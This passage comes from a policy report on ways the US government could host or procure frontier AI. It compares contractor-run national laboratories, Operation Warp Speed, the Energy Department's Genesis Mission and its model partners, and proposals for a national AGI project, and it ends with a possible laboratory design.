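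The contractor still hires the staff. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, belongs to the government, but its employees work for a company that the University of Chicago set up to run it. The company doesn't have to follow civil service rules on hiring and pay. The Energy Department approves the choice of director and of a few other senior staff.

The government reimburses the contractor's costs, including salaries, and usually pays a fee on top. Federal law limits how much of any one contractor employee's pay the government will cover. The limit was $671,000 in 2025, which is about one and a half times the most that DARPA can pay but less than half of OpenAI's average stock award. An agency head may make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers, and the contractor may add its own money.

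The government owns the land, buildings and equipment. The contractor can generally take ownership of its staff's inventions, while the government keeps a free license to use them. Ownership of a trained AI model would depend on the contract's terms on software and data, though these normally give the government very broad rights.

The department decides what work to pay for, and it can end the contract early or choose a new contractor when it expires. Congress can stop the work by refusing to fund it. In 1993 it canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after the government had spent about $2 billion. The staff there also worked for a contractor, so being outside the civil service does not protect jobs from cuts by Congress.

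For AI, the most useful feature of these laboratories may be that staff can stay when the contractor changes. Los Alamos has changed operators twice since 2005, and most employees kept their jobs both times. Unlike the Pentagon's special hires, laboratory staff are not limited to six years of service. They are also not directly covered by the criminal conflict-of-interest law that might force a federal employee to sell AI company shares, although the Energy Department requires its contractors to police conflicts of interest.

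Some delays remain even when a contractor runs the laboratory. Classified work still requires a security clearance, and normally US citizenship, whereas the laboratories that do open research employ many foreign scientists. The department also supervises its contractors closely. A commission that Congress created reported in 2015 that trust between the department and its contractors had eroded, partly because officials often told the laboratories how to do their work instead of what to achieve. An AI laboratory supervised this way could lose much of the speed it gained by avoiding the civil service.

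### Operation Warp Speed

The government used a different structure for Operation Warp Speed, the program it began in May 2020 to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. A small central staff, mostly from the Pentagon and the health department, picked several companies, helped them get supplies and placed very large orders before anyone knew which vaccines would work.

Pfizer's $1.95 billion order, for example, was for 100 million doses, and the government would pay only if regulators authorized the vaccine and the company delivered it. Moderna also received money to develop and test its vaccine. Regulators authorized both vaccines in December 2020, seven months after Operation Warp Speed began. The program was not the only reason they were ready so soon, since the companies had started work earlier and drew on many years of publicly funded research. But its orders let the companies build up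 production before the trials ended.

The program also got around the rules on company shares by hiring its chief scientist, Moncef Slaoui, as a contractor instead of a federal employee. Slaoui, a former executive of the drug company GSK, sold his shares in Moderna but kept those in GSK, which was developing a vaccine with Sanofi that the program supported. Critics complained, with some justification, that this avoided the disclosure and divestment rules for officials.

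The government could place a similar order for AI, perhaps promising $2 billion for the use of a model that passes certain tests. This would suit a well-defined product, such as software that finds and repairs flaws in old government systems. It would work less well for a general model, because no test like a clinical trial could show that the model was safe for every use. The government would also own only what it had ordered, just as Warp Speed bought doses while the companies kept the vaccines' designs, the factories and the staff.

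### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department is testing how far it can combine these two patterns. In November 2025 President Trump ordered it to start the Genesis Mission, an effort to connect the government's supercomputers, scientific data and research facilities with AI. According to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026), the aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Nobody has a good way to measure that, so the department will find it hard to show whether the mission has succeeded.

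The first money came on December 10. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced more than $320 million for four things:

- A cloud service to share AI models and scientific data.
- A consortium to build "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering.
- 14 projects in robotics and automated laboratories.
- 37 awards to prepare data and refine models.

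That is less than OpenAI has recently been losing every three days, but it went to scientific uses of AI, most of which are much cheaper than training a frontier model. The modeling consortium comes closest to hosting frontier AI development, because national laboratory staff are supposed to build models with the department's own data and facilities.

Eight days later the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organizations, nearly all of them companies. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI among them. The organizations signed memorandums of understanding, which usually record an intention to cooperate and don't oblige either side to spend money. Some already had projects with the laboratories, and others had only expressed interest.

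The program has grown quickly since. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government was committing more than $5 billion to expand it, and the department chose its first 278 projects (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). In October the department awarded $159 million to 12 larger projects, an average of about $13 million each. The projects listed in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) include a simulation of a fusion machine, a system to map underground heat and a tool to design chips for use in space. They apply AI to particular scientific problems, so most of the money is not going into a general model.

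In October, 11 companies also promised the Genesis Mission $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1.7 billion from Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). A credit probably costs the company less than its face value and introduces scientists to its products. *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) describes companies contributing in the hope of later revenue.

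The department deals with many of these partners through an intermediary, TechWerx, which the nonprofit RTI International operates. TechWerx administers the consortium they belong to, and the consortium's tasks include arranging agreements. This is another way to keep routine business out of a federal office.

Some scientists fear that Genesis will take money from other research. In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs Genesis, disputed reports that his office was diverting funds.

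### The machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge

The department is also getting computers that could train large models. In October 2025 it announced two systems for Argonne, Solstice and Equinox, in partnership with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. Solstice is to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which would make it the largest AI supercomputer in the department's laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025). xAI's Memphis cluster had twice as many chips that year, though most of them were an older type than Solstice's.

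Companies will apparently help pay for Solstice and get to use it. DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer* describes a partnership that includes "industry investments and use cases". The laboratory's computing center, ALCF, describes both systems as "still in early stages of development" in *Genesis Mission*.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee made a similar deal. The department and the chipmaker AMD announced a $1 billion partnership in October 2025 for two machines, Lux and Discovery. A department official told Reuters that the companies would provide the capital and the machines, the department would host the machines, and both would share the computing power.

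These deals get the government a large computer sooner and with less public money. But a government host has to control its computers, and under these deals it would control only a share of the computing time. Scientists who study fusion, materials and the climate also expect to use these machines, and the companies that helped pay for them will want time too. To train a frontier model, the department would have to turn many of these users away for months.

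### Genesis-Science-1

The Department of Energy's most ambitious model is Genesis-Science-1, which it announced with the start-up Arcee AI in July 2026. Anyone will be able to download the weights. The department followed in August with a wider program of open models, the Genesis Open Models Initiative, and invited other organizations to contribute models and data (Department of Energy, 2026).

Arcee is doing nearly all of a developer's work. It has to obtain the computing power, choose the training data, train the model and prepare it for release. Scientists at the national laboratories will provide data, set realistic tasks and judge the results, according to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026).

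The tasks are meant to resemble a scientist's ordinary work, which might involve inheriting a decades-old Fortran program, a simulation that stopped halfway and several inconsistent logs. The model will practice in "workbenches" that contain the code, data and failed results from such a job. It has to plan the work, recover when a tool fails and leave a record that another scientist can check. Experts will judge whether the conclusion is sound. People will still approve decisions about safety, publication and the use of resources, and the model will not get unrestricted access to the department's systems.

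Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes the model as "trillion-parameter-class". Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The model would have about two and a half times as many as Arcee's largest earlier model, Trinity Large, which has 400 billion. But size is a poor guide to cost or ability. Trinity Large uses only about 13 billion of its parameters for each small piece of text it processes, so it is much cheaper to train and run than its full size suggests.

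Arcee trained four models, including Trinity Large, for about $20 million, or 2 percent of the $1 billion that researchers projected for the largest training runs by 2027. *Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that the company had $30 million in the bank when it decided to train its own models and has since raised at least $150 million, partly to expand its work with the department. NVIDIA says that Arcee used 2,048 of its Blackwell Ultra chips for a later version of Trinity Large. Solstice would have nearly 50 times as many chips, but Arcee had to get its computing power elsewhere.

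Arcee promised to release Genesis-Science-1 by the end of 2026, which was a tight schedule. The first contributors had until August 28 to deliver scientific text and code, eight days later than Arcee had first announced, and until September 14 to deliver practice tasks and tests. That left Arcee three and a half months to finish training the model, test it and publish it. A delay of a few months would not mean much, since commercial developers often miss deadlines too, and the department expects to take new contributions every three months.

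Unlike the Pentagon with Claude, the laboratories will hold the model's weights, so they can keep one version for years, retrain it on their own data and run it without Arcee's permission. But Arcee's team will have learned how to train the model, so the department would depend on that team, or another company's, for a successor.

| | Contractor-run laboratory | Operation Warp Speed | Genesis-Science-1 |
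|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the developers | The contractor | Drug companies | Arcee |
| Who provides the money or equipment | The government reimburses the contractor | The government placed advance orders; some companies also spent their own money | Arcee obtains the computing power; the laboratories contribute data and scientists' time |
| Who owns the result | The government, apart from some of the contractor's inventions | Companies owned the vaccines and the government owned the doses | Anyone may download the weights |
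| Who can stop the work | The department or Congress | The company, or the government by refusing to order more | Arcee; the department can withdraw its help |

A government developer that releases its model openly does not have to guard the weights from thieves. Open release also limits the training data, because the department must review laboratory data for release before it can enter the program, so secret weapons research will stay out. A project meant to give the United States a lead over China could not publish its best model and would need a different arrangement.

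### Reflection AI

The department has a second model supplier with much more money than the first. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024. In May 2026, the company signed a memorandum of understanding to provide what MeriTalk's *DOE Taps Reflection AI for Genesis Mission* calls the "foundational AI layer" for all 17 laboratories. At the time, Reflection had not yet released a frontier open-weight model.

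Its chief executive, Misha Laskin, argued that scientists need an open model because they have to be able to take it apart. He compared using a closed one to doing rocket science by looking at the rocket from outside. That is a good argument for using open models in research on AI itself, but a chemist who wants help with a calculation may well prefer a better closed model.

According to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026), the agreement lets the laboratories customize Reflection's models with their own data, and Reflection will use the department's computers as the models spread through Genesis projects. Reflection will probably use those computers to adapt and run the models, because it has arranged its main computing power elsewhere. In June it signed a $6.3 billion deal with SpaceX for access to Nvidia chips, and in July a $1 billion deal with the cloud provider Nebius.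 The SpaceX deal alone is larger than the federal commitment to Genesis that Kratsios announced that month, and about one and a half times DARPA's budget for 2026.

Reflection released its first model, Beam, on October 5. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Beam scored about as well as GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, in Reflection's own tests. GLM-5.2's developer had already replaced it in August. Reflection also says that Beam is three to four times as efficient as other Western open models, so it may suit a laboratory with a lot of routine work.

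Genesis is therefore a useful test of whether a government can get models it controls without training them. It hasn't yet tested whether the laboratories could host frontier development, because the department has asked companies to do the hardest part of that work.

### Proposals for a larger project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first among its recommendations. It defined AGI as AI at least as good as people at every mental task. The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give AI its highest priority rating for scarce supplies.

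The commission argued that China was racing toward the same technology and that the winner might gain a decisive advantage. It explained little about how the program would work. Despite the Manhattan Project name, long contracts with companies are closer to Operation Warp Speed than to Los Alamos, and they would not by themselves let the government host AI systems.

In *Situational Awareness*, published that June, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted that some form of government AGI project would begin by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could protect such a powerful technology from foreign spies or be trusted to control it. He thought the companies would agree to something like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's relationship with the Pentagon, rather than be seized by the government. He also expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site.

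No such project existed in early December 2026, though his deadline had not passed. He was right that officials would take AI more seriously as it improved. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also supports his view that the government will not leave all the important decisions to companies. But the government responded to that dispute by turning to another supplier, as one would expect while it has several to choose from.

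Others prefer the Apollo program as a model. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which was secret and military, Apollo was a civilian program with a public goal. NASA did some of the engineering and directed the rest, but companies built most of the hardware. The program employed about 400,000 people at its peak. An Apollo-style AI program could publish its safety research, invite allies to join and aim at something voters would recognize as a benefit, such as new medicines. But it would be a poor way to keep a dangerous capability secret. It would also need a goal as clear as landing on the moon, and it is much harder to tell when a program has built "the best AI."

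A more modest proposal is to fund whole teams at independent research organizations. A university grant usually supports one professor and some students for a few years. A "focused research organization" is a nonprofit with a full-time staff, a budget in the tens of millions of dollars and one technical problem to solve in about five years. The National Science Foundation took up a similar idea in December 2025 with its Tech Labs initiative, through which it planned to award each team $10 million to $50 million a year.

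This would suit verification and some alignment research, where a team of 30 engineers could build a tool that no professor or company has a reason to build. It would also give the team more continuity than a DARPA program does. It would not pay for frontier training, since even $50 million a year is a small fraction of the cost of one large run.

### How likely a government-led project is

Any estimate of the chance that the government will lead a frontier AI project is rough, because there have been only a few comparable projects, and most began in a war or a direct contest with a rival power. The estimate also depends on what counts as government-led. An order for $20 billion of computing power from private companies might qualify under a loose definition. A project in which the government directs the researchers and controls the weights is considerably less likely.

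### Objections and replies

Critics worry most about concentrated power. If one government laboratory had by far the best AI, the president might be able to use it for surveillance, propaganda or repression, with few people able to refuse. Forethought, a research group, argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that this risk was a strong reason not to merge the leading developers into a single project.

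Supporters reply that under private control, a handful of company executives could gain the same power, and voters could not remove them. The government at least answers to Congress, courts and inspectors general, though those checks work slowly and are weakest on secret programs. When Anthropic refused to permit certain uses of Claude, it could go to court, and other companies could decide whether to follow its example. A government-hosted laboratory would lack that independence unless the law provided it.

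The second worry is that a national project would speed up a dangerous race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would respond if the United States tried to gain a decisive lead, and might try to sabotage the project. A large, secret site would be an obvious target.

Supporters of a government project usually answer that the race is already under way and that the government could slow it more easily if it ran the American side. It could delay a training run without losing ground to a domestic rival, and could offer to hold back if China did the same. This is possible, but a project founded to beat China would have staff, budgets and support in Congress that depended on the race continuing. Its willingness to slow down would depend heavily on the goal its founders wrote down.

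A government project could also drive away researchers. Some would refuse to work for the military or on secret projects, and others could not get a security clearance. If the government forced companies to merge their teams, many people might leave the field or the country. Defenders point to Los Alamos, which still attracts excellent physicists, and to the British institute that has hired from the leading AI companies, but neither forced anyone to move. A voluntary project with good pay could probably recruit a strong team, though it might take longer than its supporters expect.

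### One possible design

If Congress decided to host frontier AI anyway, it could make the best use of the existing exemptions by putting a contractor-run laboratory under the Energy Department. A small federal office would direct the laboratory, and a separate body would test its models. The table shows where each part would come from.

| Function | What it would borrow | New law it would need |
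|---|---|---|
| Leadership | The Defense Innovation Unit's legal right to report to the secretary | A charter, with a similar right for the laboratory's federal director |
| A federal office of about 40 people | DARPA's special hiring authority | 40 new positions at DARPA's pay ceiling |
| Several hundred researchers and engineers | A contractor's freedom to hire and keep staff | None for hiring; Congress might want to approve higher reimbursed pay |
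| Computers | Other transactions and Warp Speed's large advance orders | Several years' money in advance, and a guarantee that the laboratory controls the machines |
| Safety testing | The government's existing model-testing center | A legal right to examine every model and to report its findings to Congress |
| Outside research on alignment and verification | DARPA's program managers | None |
| Use and release of the models | Nothing suitable exists | Limits on surveillance and weapons, and rules on who may approve a release |

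The federal office would choose the laboratory's goals, watch its spending and decide whether to begin the largest training runs. Its members could serve for a few years, like DARPA's program managers, because the engineers would stay at the laboratory. Paying 300 engineers and researchers the $671,000 each that the government reimburses would cost about $200 million a year, or 2 percent of the budget if the whole laboratory cost $10 billion. Doubling their pay would add little to the total, so losing good people over pay would make no sense.

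The last row of the table would be the hardest to write. If the laboratory trained a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software, the military would like to use it against foreign networks, and the owners of American power plants would like to use it to repair their own networks. Under this design, the testing center would examine the model first and send its findings to the director and Congress. The director could then release the model to the power companies, but using it as a weapon would require separate approval from the president and notice to the intelligence committees. Congress would have to settle such rules before the laboratory had a valuable model, because an administration that already held one would have less reason to accept limits.

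The laboratory would also need a contractor. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would bring an experienced team, but the chosen company would be running a government laboratory that competed with its own products, and its rivals would object. A group of universities would have fewer conflicts of interest but has never trained a frontier model. A company such as Reflection falls between the two. The most workable choice might be a new nonprofit sponsored by universities and started by a few dozen senior people from several AI companies. Recruiting them and signing leases for computers would take at least a year, and their former employers would be training better models in the meantime.
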